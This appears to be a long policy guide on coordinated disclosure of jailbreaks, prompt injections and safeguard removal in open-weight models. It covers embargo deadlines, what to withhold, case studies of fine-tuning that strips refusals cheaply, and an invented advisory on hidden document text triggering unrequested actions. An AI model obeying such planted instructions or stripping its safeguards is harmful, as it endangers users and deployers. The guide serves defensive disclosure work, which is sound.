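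The usual deadline is least suited to flaws in learned behaviour, because a corrected model could take months and won't reach every copy. The deadline should instead depend on precautions people can take. On a reasonable schedule, the developer would confirm the flaw by day 15, the main inference providers would add filters by day 30, and a warning would appear in the model card by day 45. If a corrected version is on the way, the warning can include its expected release date, but the finder needn't wait for the release.

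The choice of 45 days is a judgement. Thirty days would leave little time to involve the inference providers after the developer has confirmed the flaw, and 90 would give attackers twice as long to find it. If the finding is a jailbreak technique that attackers already know, a few days' notice to the developer is enough.

The finder could also announce early that a flaw exists. Willis (2025) describes a Project Zero trial in which the team publishes the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no details of the flaw itself. For an open-weight model, such a notice could reach makers of derivatives whom the finder can't identify. Attackers would also learn where to look. This matters little for a popular chatbot that people are already trying to jailbreak, but the notice could attract attention to a robot policy that few people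 have examined.

A robot vulnerability needs two dates because the owner can often take a precaution long before the maker has a fix. Project Zero still allows rare extensions for hardware, and Anthropic negotiates a timeline for software that is hard to deploy. The closest parallel is the *Disclosure Policy* of RCE Security, a small security company that allows extra time when owners must upgrade firmware by hand.

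The finder should ask how the robot gets updates before choosing a deadline, because ninety days would be too long for a robot that updates itself overnight. If the vulnerability has been shown only in simulation, the maker can use the first weeks to test it on a real robot, and in most cases the warning to owners can wait until that test is done. The maker's legal deadlines for reporting the vulnerability don't depend on the date the finder chooses.

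All recipients should work towards the same publication date, whichever deadline applies. This gives late recipients less time, as happened to X in CERT/CC's jailbreak case. Giving each company its own full embargo would be fairer to the late ones, but a finder who kept adding recipients would never publish.

### When to extend the embargo and when to end it

An extension is worthwhile if it will protect more people by a particular date. A provider that is testing a filter and needs another ten days has a good case. So does a robot maker whose technicians have visited half of its customers. Anthropic offers a 14-day extension on request to maintainers who are making progress, which is a sensible model. RCE Security expects vendors to send an update at least every two weeks while they work on a fix, and these updates would help a finder tell progress from delay.

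A finder has much less reason to delay disclosure when a developer promises a corrected model "soon" than when it commits to a date. Disagreement over whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability doesn't justify a delay, since deployers can take the same precautions whatever it is called.

Severity is harder to account for, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* notes that the two shorter policies treat it differently. Anthropic sets shorter deadlines for serious flaws. Project Zero ignores severity when setting dates because it doesn't change how likely attackers are to find a flaw. The earlier calculation comparing secrecy with publication partly supports Project Zero. If each attack does twice as much damage, the harm doubles both under secrecy and after publication, so the best time to publish stays the same.

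Severity can still affect the date indirectly. Maintainers should repair the worst flaws first, so a shorter deadline for those flaws is more realistic. Deployers are also more likely to act on a warning about leaked medical records than on one about rude answers. The case for publishing early gets stronger as more of them act.

Four developments should normally end an embargo before its deadline:

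- **Attackers are using the flaw.** The finder should allow no more than seven days, and less if deployers can already protect themselves.
- **A working attack is public.** Secrecy now mainly keeps the information from people who could defend themselves.
- **The planned precautions are ready.** If the filters and the warning are in place on day 25, there is little reason to wait until day 45.
- **Nobody intends to act.** OpenAI's policy allows publication if a vendor is unlikely to take appropriate action. For open weights, the finder should first check whether an inference provider or hosting site would act instead.

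A private report of the same flaw from a second finder shows that other people can find it, but doesn't show that attackers know about it. The report is a reason to refuse an extension and perhaps bring the deadline forward.

### A calendar with a silent developer and a leak

Suppose a tester finds that hidden instructions in an email can make assistants built on an open-weight model reveal other customers' records. The weakness is in the official weights, so the proposed deadline is 45 days. The developer never answers, and details of the attack leak.

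| Day | What happens | What the finder does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The finding is repeatable | Reports it to the developer, gives day 45 as the publication date and publishes a hash of the report |
| 7 | The developer hasn't replied | Writes again through a different contact |
| 15 | The developer still hasn't replied | Takes the case to CERT/CC and asks it to keep the original date |
| 18 | CERT/CC accepts the case | Agrees that CERT/CC should warn three inference providers, which start work on a filter |
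| 20 | Someone posts the working attack on a public forum | Confirms that the attack is the same one, and tells CERT/CC and the providers that the embargo is over |
| 21 | Deployers need advice | Publishes a warning with CERT/CC that names the model and advises deployers to cut off their assistants' access to other customers' records |
| 27 | Two providers have a working filter | Adds their names to the warning |
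| 45 | The developer still hasn't replied | Publishes a fuller report, including the dates of the unanswered messages |

The hash on day 0 lets the finder prove later that they already had the report, without revealing its contents. Anthropic posts hashes of its own findings on its dashboard. If the attack leaks, the finder has less reason to rush out a full report to claim credit.

Day 15 comes from Anthropic's new policy, under which a report goes to a coordinator if the developer doesn't respond, but the publication date stays the same. CERT/CC normally counts 45 days from its own first attempt to contact the vendor, so its default date here would be about day 60 or later. CERT/CC negotiates dates with reporters, so the finder can ask for day 45 instead. If CERT/CC reached the right person on day 18, the developer would still have 27 days, and a 14-day extension for real progress would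 move publication to day 59.

The response on day 20 depends on what leaked. The working attack is now public, so waiting another seven days would leave deployers uninformed while attackers could already use it. Project Zero and Anthropic both allow earlier publication in this situation. The finder's warning doesn't have to repeat the attack, since deployers can restrict an assistant's access without knowing how the attack works. If someone had posted only a rumour of a serious flaw, the finder could have kept the embargo and asked the providers to finish their filters sooner.

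If the same leak affected a factory robot, the maker should tell owners on day 20 to keep people out of the robot's reach, even if some details were still unconfirmed.

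## Choosing what to publish and what to withhold

When the embargo ends, the finder still has to decide how much to publish. The finder can release each part of a finding separately. The table lists the parts roughly from safest to most dangerous.

| Part of the finding | What defenders gain | What attackers gain | Can the finder undo the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | A reason to look for advice and limit what the model can do | A hint that searching is worthwhile | No, but the hint alone does little harm |
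| Which models have it | They learn whether they are exposed | A list of targets | The finder can correct the list but not withdraw it |
| Success rates | A measure of urgency and a way to compare models and settings | The name of the easiest target | As above |
| The general method | Enough to design filters and test other models | A starting point for skilled attackers | No |
| Working inputs | Exact tests for a filter or corrected model | An attack that anyone can copy | No, and they keep working on old copies of the weights |
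| Attack code | A way to test many models | New attacks on demand, including on models the finder never tested | No |
| Modified weights | Material for studying how the change works | A model without safeguards, with no skill needed | No, because others re-upload them |
| Harmful outputs | Proof of severity, for specialists who can judge it | The dangerous information itself | No, and repairing the model doesn't help |

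It makes sense to publish less at first, because the finder can always publish more later. This matters most for modified weights, which other people may keep distributing after the uploader deletes them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 Hugging Face repositories associated with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original uncensored models and 8,164 held compressed copies of such models, more than two for every original.

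### How researchers have divided their findings

Barton-Cooper, whose jailbreak report to SpaceXAI got only an automatic reply, published a partial account of a jailbreak that worked on many models. He gave the success rate for each of 23 models on 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks, and named the broad techniques involved. He withheld the prompt template and how it combined those techniques. He reported which components of the template mattered most, but identified them only by number. AI safety institutes and affected developers can request the full version.

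His reasons were that every technique was already published, that the results would help defenders and the public, and that the template was the main danger. The results do help defenders. For example, turning on the reasoning mode of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, cut the success rate from 99% to 24%, so a deployer can change one setting and test the effect. But Barton-Cooper acknowledged that attackers can use the same figures to find the weakest models.

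Later events only partly support his choice. Some developers fixed the problem, while others released new models without addressing it. Another jailbreaker, known as Pliny, independently published a prompt built on similar techniques, so keeping the template secret probably protects less than it seemed to. Secrecy still has some value for open-weight models, because the template would keep working on existing copies of the most vulnerable ones.

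The jailbreak also shows how easily a finder can publish an attack by accident. Barton-Cooper had planned to release research software that contained an earlier form of the prompt, and then found that he could turn that prompt into a jailbreak in two or three hours. Before releasing tools and test data, researchers should check them for material that could easily be turned into an attack.

#### Withheld weights in 2023 and 2024

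In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200. They withheld the altered weights, the training data and the method because others could misuse them. They also pointed out that an uncensored Llama 2 model of the same size was already public. On one set of harmful requests, that model refused 13% of the time and BadLlama refused 2%. Human reviewers also found BadLlama's answers more helpful, so releasing it would have given attackers a better model than they already had.

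In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did the same to a larger model and explained their choice more fully. To prevent direct misuse, in which someone uses the researchers' altered model, they withheld the weights and secured them against theft. They named the general technique and the cost but withheld the dataset and exact methods to prevent misuse via replication, in which someone repeats the work.

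The second precaution caused little delay. Volkov (2024) reports in *Badllama 3* that a high-quality version of Llama 3 70B without safeguards became public 20 days after the model came out. The maker of that version used a different technique, so hiding the 2023 methods would not have stopped its release. Volkov also puts the cost of removing the safeguards from Llama 3 70B at under $2.50. Gade and colleagues had correctly predicted that people would keep publishing unrestricted versions of more capable models.

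The first precaution, withholding the weights, is harder to judge because nobody can observe the misuse that a public copy might have caused. Withholding them did little harm, since developers could still learn from the papers that their safeguards were easy to remove.

#### Researchers who published more

JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks and defences, includes a repository of attack material. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defends publishing this material, arguing that the code for most attacks was already public and that developers can train models on jailbreak examples. It also predicts that easier comparison will lead to stronger defences. Defences have improved on some hosted models. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak worked on every request to Claude 3.7 Sonnet but failed on every request to three newer Anthropic models. This fits the prediction but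 doesn't show that public attack code caused the improvement.

*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) went further and provided a database of attack features and prompt templates while its researchers were still notifying the affected companies. They considered the material essential for helping defenders understand which combinations get past filters. That is a reason to share it with defenders, but the researchers could have sent it to the companies privately first. Public release makes more sense for reaching people who run open-weight models and can't be contacted, though a description of the attack would often be enough for them.

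*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares ways to remove refusals from models. Young released the code and all the altered models except five variants of one Google model. This lets other researchers rerun the tests, but it also gives everyone else models that refuse less.

Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) made almost the opposite choice to Lermen and colleagues. In *Illusory Safety*, they censored dangerous details in the example outputs but described their training data and procedure. The censoring keeps those details from readers, but the description gives more help to someone who wants to produce other such outputs. A finder who withholds one part should check whether readers could recreate it from the rest.

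### What conferences require

Academic conferences generally expect researchers to share their material and ask them to justify any exceptions. USENIX, which runs a leading security conference, requires an open-science appendix for its 2027 meeting and strongly encourages an ethics appendix. It can reject papers on ethical grounds. The ethics rule is looser than the previous year's, which required every submission to analyse how the work could affect different groups, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*.

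In 2026, USENIX Security let researchers withhold material over ethical concerns, such as those about exploits for unpatched flaws, but still expected them to share the rest. Researchers had to give their reason when they submitted the paper, and reviewers decided whether it was good enough, according to the conference's *Submission instructions*. A paper would lose its acceptance if the researchers failed to provide the material they had promised.

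ACM CCS, another security conference, follows the 2026 USENIX ethics policy. *ExploitBench* (2026), a test of AI agents' hacking ability, reproduces open-science instructions that match those of CCS. These instructions allow researchers to withhold an attack if releasing it too early would be dangerous, and encourage them to offer partial, synthetic or redacted material instead.

The machine-learning conferences ask for less detail. On the NeurIPS checklist, which *C3H* (2026) reproduces, researchers state whether they have described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The suggested safeguards include usage restrictions and safety filters, which offer little protection once someone has downloaded the weights. *C3H* describes an attack on recommender systems but answers "not applicable" because it releases no attack models. The question therefore mainly covers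 released files, and a paper that explains a dangerous method in full could give the same answer.

ICML's calls for papers in 2024 and 2025 required a statement on the work's broader impact but allowed a standard sentence if nothing needed special attention. A finder should check the current call, since these rules change from year to year.

A conference deadline does not have to shorten an embargo. USENIX's next submission deadline is 26 January 2027, and final papers are due on 3 June. If a finder reported a flaw on the day of submission, a 45-day embargo would end on 12 March, well before the final paper was due. But reviewers would read the paper during the embargo, so the submitted version should leave out working inputs unless reviewers need them to judge the work.

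*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 peer-reviewed papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Exactly half released their source code or prompts. In the papers that withheld them, the review found no other concrete countermeasure. Withholding alone gives defenders no advice, so a finder who keeps an attack private should still tell deployers what they can do about it.

### Replication without the full attack

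One objection to withholding inputs or code is that other researchers can't check the result. The finder might have made a mistake, chosen unusually easy requests or exaggerated the attack's success. This is a serious problem because researchers in this field measure success differently. Young found that counting refusal phrases and using an automatic judge gave results that differed by an average of 7 percentage points per model.

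A finder can still publish much of the work. *Residual Paving* (2026), a study of selective changes to a model's refusals, recommends publishing the evaluation code and overall results, and redacting harmful answers or limiting access to them. A finder could also publish the score for each answer without its text. Other researchers could then check the statistics and apply the same evaluation to their own attacks.

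Readers can't confirm that the original attack works without its exact prompts. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that develop over a conversation, withholds its prompts because they would help attackers more than research, but offers the full material to researchers on request. This is better than giving no access to the evidence, but it depends on one person answering emails and being willing to help critics.

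A stronger solution is for the finder to give everything to an independent group before publication. That group can run the attack on the official weights and publish the success rate it gets. Because the weights are open, the group can do this even after the developer releases a new version.

### When similar methods are already public

Another objection is that withholding protects little when attackers can easily get something similar. For example, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored language models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. Downloads varied widely, and the tenth most popular model had about 2.6 million. Download counts don't measure how many people used a model or what they did with it.

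The marginal-risk argument applies here only if the public alternative closely matches what would be released. Young compared older and newer models from the same families and found that, after one class of refusal-removal methods, the newer models still refused up to 37 percentage points more often than their predecessors. The existence of an uncensored older model therefore doesn't show that publishing an uncensored newer one is harmless.

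Even if a close alternative exists, the finder needs a reason to publish. Defenders rarely need another set of weights without safeguards, but they may well need a new test for their filters. The existence of an alternative is therefore a better argument for releasing examples of a familiar jailbreak than for releasing modified weights.

Researchers can also withhold too much. *ADVERSA* names its general approaches because earlier papers had already described them. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that its researchers are withholding their findings to give companies time to respond, but the title already reveals the type of attack. Withholding code may achieve little if a title, abstract or presentation reveals the useful idea.

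### Sharing with people the finder has checked

Controlled sharing means giving sensitive material only to people who need it and whom the finder has good reason to trust. These people may work for an affected developer, a government institute or a research group that wants to repeat the result.

The finder should ask for the requester's name, employer and purpose, then confirm the request through the employer's published contact details, because anyone can enter false information on a form. The finder and the requester should also agree in writing on how the requester will store the material, who else may see it and when the requester must delete it.

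The safest option is to let people use the attack without giving them a copy. Murphy and colleagues offer demonstrations of their altered models to researchers, journalists and other professionals. If the model stays on the finder's computers, the finder can monitor its use. The finder can also end access, which few other forms of release allow, although users can still save the outputs.

Vetting favors people at well-known universities, who can prove who they are more easily than independent researchers or volunteers who maintain derivatives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a third-party clearinghouse that would check people's identities, notify affected companies and relevant government bodies together, and host shared data for training filters. Such a body could apply the same test to everyone, but its collection of attacks would need strong security.

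### Stricter limits for weapons, cyberattacks and robots

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that non-disclosure agreements should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, and let researchers describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable delay. This is a good general limit for hosted models. For open weights, a fix doesn't make a working input safe to publish, because people can still run the old version.

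**Chemical and biological weapons.** The finder should not publish working inputs, attack code, modified weights or harmful outputs, even after the disclosure deadline. The finder should share a new method only with the developer, a suitable government institute and others who can reduce the danger. If the method is already well known, the finder can name its general type. The finder should name the model only if someone can act on the warning. If inference providers can add a filter, the finder can name it once they have.

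Expert reviews may also contain details that should be withheld. A biologist who checked some of the answers from Barton-Cooper's tests judged that they sometimes had gaps or scientific errors but still gave extensive, actionable detail. Publishing that conclusion helps readers judge the severity, but listing the errors would help an attacker correct them.

**Serious cyber misuse.** The same limits should apply if a jailbreak helps people attack hospitals, power networks or many computers at once. Finders can use the severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic published with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to help decide whether a case is this serious. If the model's answer contains a working attack on unpatched software, the finder has a second vulnerability to report to the software's maker. *ExploitBench* largely avoids this problem by testing agents on old, patched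 vulnerabilities.

**Inputs that could make a robot injure someone.** The finder should name the affected policy, describe the dangerous movement and say what precaution to take, but withhold the adversarial patch or exact instruction. Researchers have published details of flaws in Unitree robots, but a working input that could cause an injury should stay private while exposed robots remain in use, even if the maker is slow to respond. A maker can sometimes find and update every affected robot, so this restriction may eventually end, unlike the one on weapons jailbreaks.

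### A model advisory

This advisory describes an invented flaw in an invented model. It gives deployers enough information to protect themselves but omits the material needed to repeat the attack.

> **Marlin-12B-Instruct: hidden text can trigger unrequested actions**
>
> **Published:** 14 December 2026
>
> **Affected:** Official weights, versions 1.0 to 1.2, and two of three derivatives tested. File hashes are attached.
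>
> **Problem:** An assistant built on Marlin may send messages or delete files when it reads a document containing hidden instructions.
>
> **Evidence:** The attack worked in 214 of 300 trials (71%). With clean documents, the assistant took unrequested actions in 2 of 300 (1%). The finder knows of no real attacks.
>
> **What to do now:** Require a person to approve every message and deletion. Give the assistant read-only access where possible.
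>
> **Fix:** The developer, Alder Labs, expects to release version 1.3 in February 2027. Existing copies and derivatives will not update themselves.
>
> **Withheld:** Test documents and attack code. Affected developers and national response teams can request them from the coordinator.
>
> **Credit:** R. Osei

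## Handling a report as the developer of an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model can investigate a report much as a software company would. Fixing the flaw is harder because the developer can update only its own service. Anyone else running the model has to install the fix or act on a warning.

### Acknowledging and reproducing the report

The first reply should confirm that a person has read the report, name a contact and give a date for the next message. Some companies may hesitate to send even this, since a record of the flaw could help someone sue them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that liability worries AI companies, and cite as evidence OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by frontier AI. OpenAI later retreated from that position.

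The testimony shows that a company wanted less liability, but not that any company ignores reports to avoid it. Ignoring a report may also protect a company less than its lawyers hope, since the finder keeps a dated copy and may publish it.

The developer should then try to reproduce the flaw on the exact file in the report, identified by its hash, with the same chat template, settings and seeds. This is only possible if it has kept every version it released. It should not test on its own hosted service, where filters may block an attack that still works on downloaded copies. If the hash belongs to a derivative, the developer should run the attack on both the derivative and the official weights before deciding who has to act. If the attack fails, it should send the finder its settings and results before closing the case, since a small difference in the template may explain the failure.

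### Grading severity with the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework

Disagreement over how serious a jailbreak is can lead to users losing access to a model, as a dispute in June 2026 showed. Researchers at Amazon and other companies had reportedly jailbroken Claude Fable 5 and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. According to CNAS (2026), a US think tank, Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 from the public altogether. It described the finding as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and the severity remains contested.

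According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic concluded that the industry lacked a consistent way to assess jailbreaks, and began developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic has published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, which scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What lowers the score | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers could already do as much with existing tools, or need expertise to pick out the answers that work | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
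| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes effort and skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | The technique takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

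The grader adds the scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise the level from the total is a minimum, which the grader can raise, for example if no fix is likely soon or one of the outputs is dangerous on its own.

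Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

An uncensored copy of an open-weight model is plausibly one of the existing tools against which the framework measures capability gain. If such a copy gives equally good answers, a new jailbreak of the official weights adds no capability and gets CJS-0, even if the model is very useful to attackers. That grade may be right for the jailbreak, but the developer still has to deal with a dangerous model.

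The discoverability score is zero while a trusted finder keeps the technique secret and jumps to its maximum on publication. A developer should therefore calculate the level twice, once for the embargo and once for the day it ends.

The lack of a near-term fix is a reason to raise the grade, but almost no jailbreak of released weights has such a fix. Raising every grade for this reason would make the scale less useful for deciding what to handle first. It would be better to record separately how many exposed users a remedy could reach.

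The framework covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has no scale for chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic places fraud and scams outside the scope of the safeguards it describes. The framework also isn't designed for planted backdoors, assistants that leak their own users' records, or robots that injure someone. For these, the developer can record who could get hurt, what an attacker would need, and how many deployments are exposed. For biological risks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a rubric could draw on the BioTIER standard.

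Developers have a conflict of interest when they grade reports, even on a shared scale. They like to advertise that their models withstand testing, so they have a reason to give low scores, and the CJS minimum is only as reliable as the scores that produce it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their grading rules and let finders appeal to an independent expert. If a developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and count it in published statistics. Appeals would be particularly useful for open-weight models because the expert could run the attack without the developer's help.

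### Finding the affected derivatives

Model pages on Hugging Face can name the model a derivative comes from, but the uploader supplies that information. Unlabelled derivatives are harder to find. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) explains that responders also can't tell whether a fault in one came from the parent model or from later fine-tuning. Cisco's tool first compares the models' configurations and structure, which it can do without loading the weights.

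Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a model's family tree from its weights. Charting all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of pairwise comparisons, but a developer handling one report only needs to compare candidate models with its own. For 10,000 candidates, that takes 10,000 comparisons, rather than the roughly 50 million needed to compare every pair.

These methods still miss many derivatives. They work poorly on models merged from several parents and on distilled models, which are trained on another model's answers. Developers can also build a watermark, a hidden identifying signal, into the weights before release. But Casper and colleagues cite tests in which common changes such as compression and fine-tuning made watermarks undetectable.

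The developer should test the most widely used derivatives and tell their makers the results. It should also consider other companies' models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. If a jailbreak works on both, the hosted service needs a fix before anyone publishes the jailbreak.

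### What each remedy can reach

| Remedy | Who benefits | Who remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the developer's hosted service | Everyone affected by use of that service, at once | Anyone affected by copies running elsewhere |
| Corrected release | Deployers who download it and switch | Users of old copies and of derivatives built on them |
| Separate safety classifier | Deployers who install it and leave it on | People harmed by someone who turns it off |
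| Warning in the documentation | People who read the current page | People who downloaded the model earlier or use a derivative |
| Removal from hosting sites | People who would have downloaded the flawed file | Users of existing copies and of copies on other sites |
| Notice to large deployers | Their customers, if the deployers act | Users of small or unknown deployments |

The developer can add a **filter to its hosted service** within days and without anyone's cooperation, but it then risks closing the case while copies of the model elsewhere remain vulnerable. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that the Chinese company Z.AI can guard its own service but not copies of its GLM models on other people's hardware.

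A **corrected release** is the only remedy that changes the model's learned behaviour. It should have a new version number so that deployers can identify it. Training on the finder's examples may block only those examples, so the developer should test the new version on fresh ones and let the finder try to break it. Retraining can also cause new problems. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating the affected safety tests after any material change to a model's training. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI.

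A **safety classifier** is a separate model that checks requests and answers. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have each released one alongside their open-weight models. A classifier reads text, so the same one can often protect a derivative as well as the original model, and the developer can update it without retraining either. Anyone running their own copy can switch the classifier off, but Tse and colleagues still consider such tools useful against accidents and unsophisticated attackers, and as a starting point for deployers who build their own protections.

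A warning takes almost no effort to publish, and it can help people the developer can't identify. It should name the affected versions and give a precaution that deployers can take immediately. The developer should also send it to the makers of known derivatives and ask them to republish it, because users of those derivatives may never visit the original model's page.

**Removal** makes the most sense for a tampered copy when a clean version is available. Taking down a flawed official version slows its spread but also stops honest researchers from checking the finding. The developer can keep an archived copy and give it to researchers it has vetted.

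**Notifying large deployers** may protect the most people for the effort, since one inference provider can add a filter for all its customers. The developer should ask each company to confirm what it has done, because sending an email doesn't show that anyone is safer.

The best combination of remedies depends on who is running the model when the harm occurs. A notice, a classifier and a corrected release can all help a company whose assistant leaks records, but someone using their own copy to plan an attack will ignore every remedy. In that case, the developer can only stop its own service from helping, ask other providers to do the same, and make the next model safer.

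The developer should credit the finder in its advisory and release notes, unless the finder prefers to stay anonymous. If several people reported the flaw independently, the developer can name them all with the date of each report. Crediting only the employee who trained the correction would discourage future reports.

### Why old versions stay in use

Nobody has to adopt a corrected release, and many people have reasons not to. A company that switches has to test its product again, because the new version may answer differently. Someone who fine-tuned the old version may have lost the data or moved on to another project. Someone who wants a model without safeguards has good reason to keep the old one.

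Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators, shows how long an old version can stay in use. Its developer released version 1 in 2022 and version 2 that November, after filtering explicit images out of version 2's training data. Yet Casper and colleagues report that two 2025 studies highlighted version 1 as one of the models commonly used for deepfakes. People who make such images may have deliberately avoided the filtered version, so the example is better evidence of how misuse persists than of how quickly an ordinary business would update.

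Download counts don't measure how quickly users switch to a corrected release. They record when someone downloads a file, but not when that person stops using the previous version. A developer can get a better idea by asking large inference providers what share of their traffic goes to each version. The developer should also count derivatives. If 40% of deployments run the official weights and half of these switch to the corrected release, 80% of all deployments still don't run it.

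### Reducing the risk before release

Because remedies reach so few copies, the developer has to do most of the work before publishing the weights. It needs to know what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards, which ordinary safety tests don't measure.

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss in 2025 is the best-known example. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing and trained a version of the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks. It trained this version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing, and on security competitions that involve breaking into practice systems. It then compared the altered model with other open and closed models.

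The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. The altered model may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not add substantially to the danger already posed by existing models, and released it.

This approach tests a realistic threat, and people have since published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards. But Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI judged the model against a standard that keeps changing, using its own framework and without outside oversight. If every developer compares its model only with the latest rivals, small increases can add up to a large one. The results also don't cover flaws outside biology and hacking, such as an assistant that obeys hidden instructions.

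Few other developers report comparable tests. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, argues that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. The paper proposes four practices to correct this and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

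Tse and colleagues make the same criticism and set out what they think a developer should test instead:

- **Deliberate tampering.** Testers try to get the most dangerous performance they can from the weights.
- **A range of changes.** Fine-tuning is only one possibility. Testers should also try compression, merging and direct edits to the weights.
- **Full access for auditors.** Outsiders need the weights and the model's internal calculations, because questions and answers alone don't show what tampering could achieve.
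- **Comparison with existing tools.** This shows how much danger the release would add.

Casper and colleagues found a similar gap when they read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Six mentioned filtering or otherwise selecting training data for safety, and only gpt-oss reported tests of deliberate tampering. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or making its copies traceable. Developers may take precautions they don't report, so these figures measure disclosure better than practice. Casper also co-wrote the RAND paper, so the two reviews are not fully independent.

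#### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, several of which concern safeguards that would survive in a downloaded copy. The most promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, since a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model never had. Filtering out a whole scientific field seems to give longer-lasting protection than filtering out rude language or examples of harmful compliance. One filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

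Filtering doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. A model can also use dangerous information it is given later. In one experiment, a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a suitable scientific paper. Filtering is even harder for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

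Developers can also train the finished model to resist tampering. Researchers often report that such defences withstand thousands of training examples, but independent testers have broken even the best within several hundred training steps. The two figures are not directly comparable because one step can use many examples. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

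#### Releasing in stages

A developer can offer a model through its own service before publishing the weights. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, according to the framework it helped write. Selected security partners tested the model first, and then Z.AI opened wider access through its service. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Jailbreak reports are most valuable during the hosted stage, because the developer can still fix a flaw before it gets into public copies of the model and their derivatives. The developer should therefore open its reporting channel before it releases the weights and set aside time to act on reports. Staged release won't catch every flaw, since some attacks need the weights and users will find new uses for the model later.

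### Signing the files and what deployers must do

Microsoft and NVIDIA's joint guidance of October 2026 advises deployers to check a model's origin through cryptographic signing. The developer signs the files with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has changed them since. A signature is stronger evidence than a hash on a download page, because an attacker who took over the page could replace both the file and its hash but couldn't produce a valid signature without the secret key. The guidance tells deployers to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

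A flawed version keeps its valid signature after the developer withdraws it. The developer should also publish a signed list of withdrawn versions, which deployers' software could check automatically.

The guidance leaves most of the remaining work to deployers. According to Help Net Security, it describes the original provider's safeguards as "no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. Deployers have to identify what could go wrong in their use of the model and supply the controls, such as filters, access restrictions, limits on the number of requests and human oversight. They also have to watch for new variants, changes to the sites that distribute the model and newly reported vulnerabilities.

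This division is realistic, since only the deployer knows whether a model can read medical records or move a robot arm. Microsoft and NVIDIA also warn that retrained weights may arrive too late, so they recommend controls that deployers can update quickly. But a small company may not have anyone who can do this work. Even without control over the copies, the developer can help by providing a tested classifier, recommended settings and security notices that deployers can subscribe to.

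### Whether outsiders repair open models

Supporters of open release argue that outsiders can repair flaws as well as find them. NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* describes closed models as single points of failure that can go wrong in ways outsiders can't detect. With open weights, outsiders can also continue the work if the original developer loses interest or shuts down.

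Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier, and some of that research needs direct access to the weights.

Outsiders can also repair an open-weight model. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, and published the new weights as R1 1776. It didn't need DeepSeek's permission or help. Outsiders could have documented the censorship in a closed model but not removed it.

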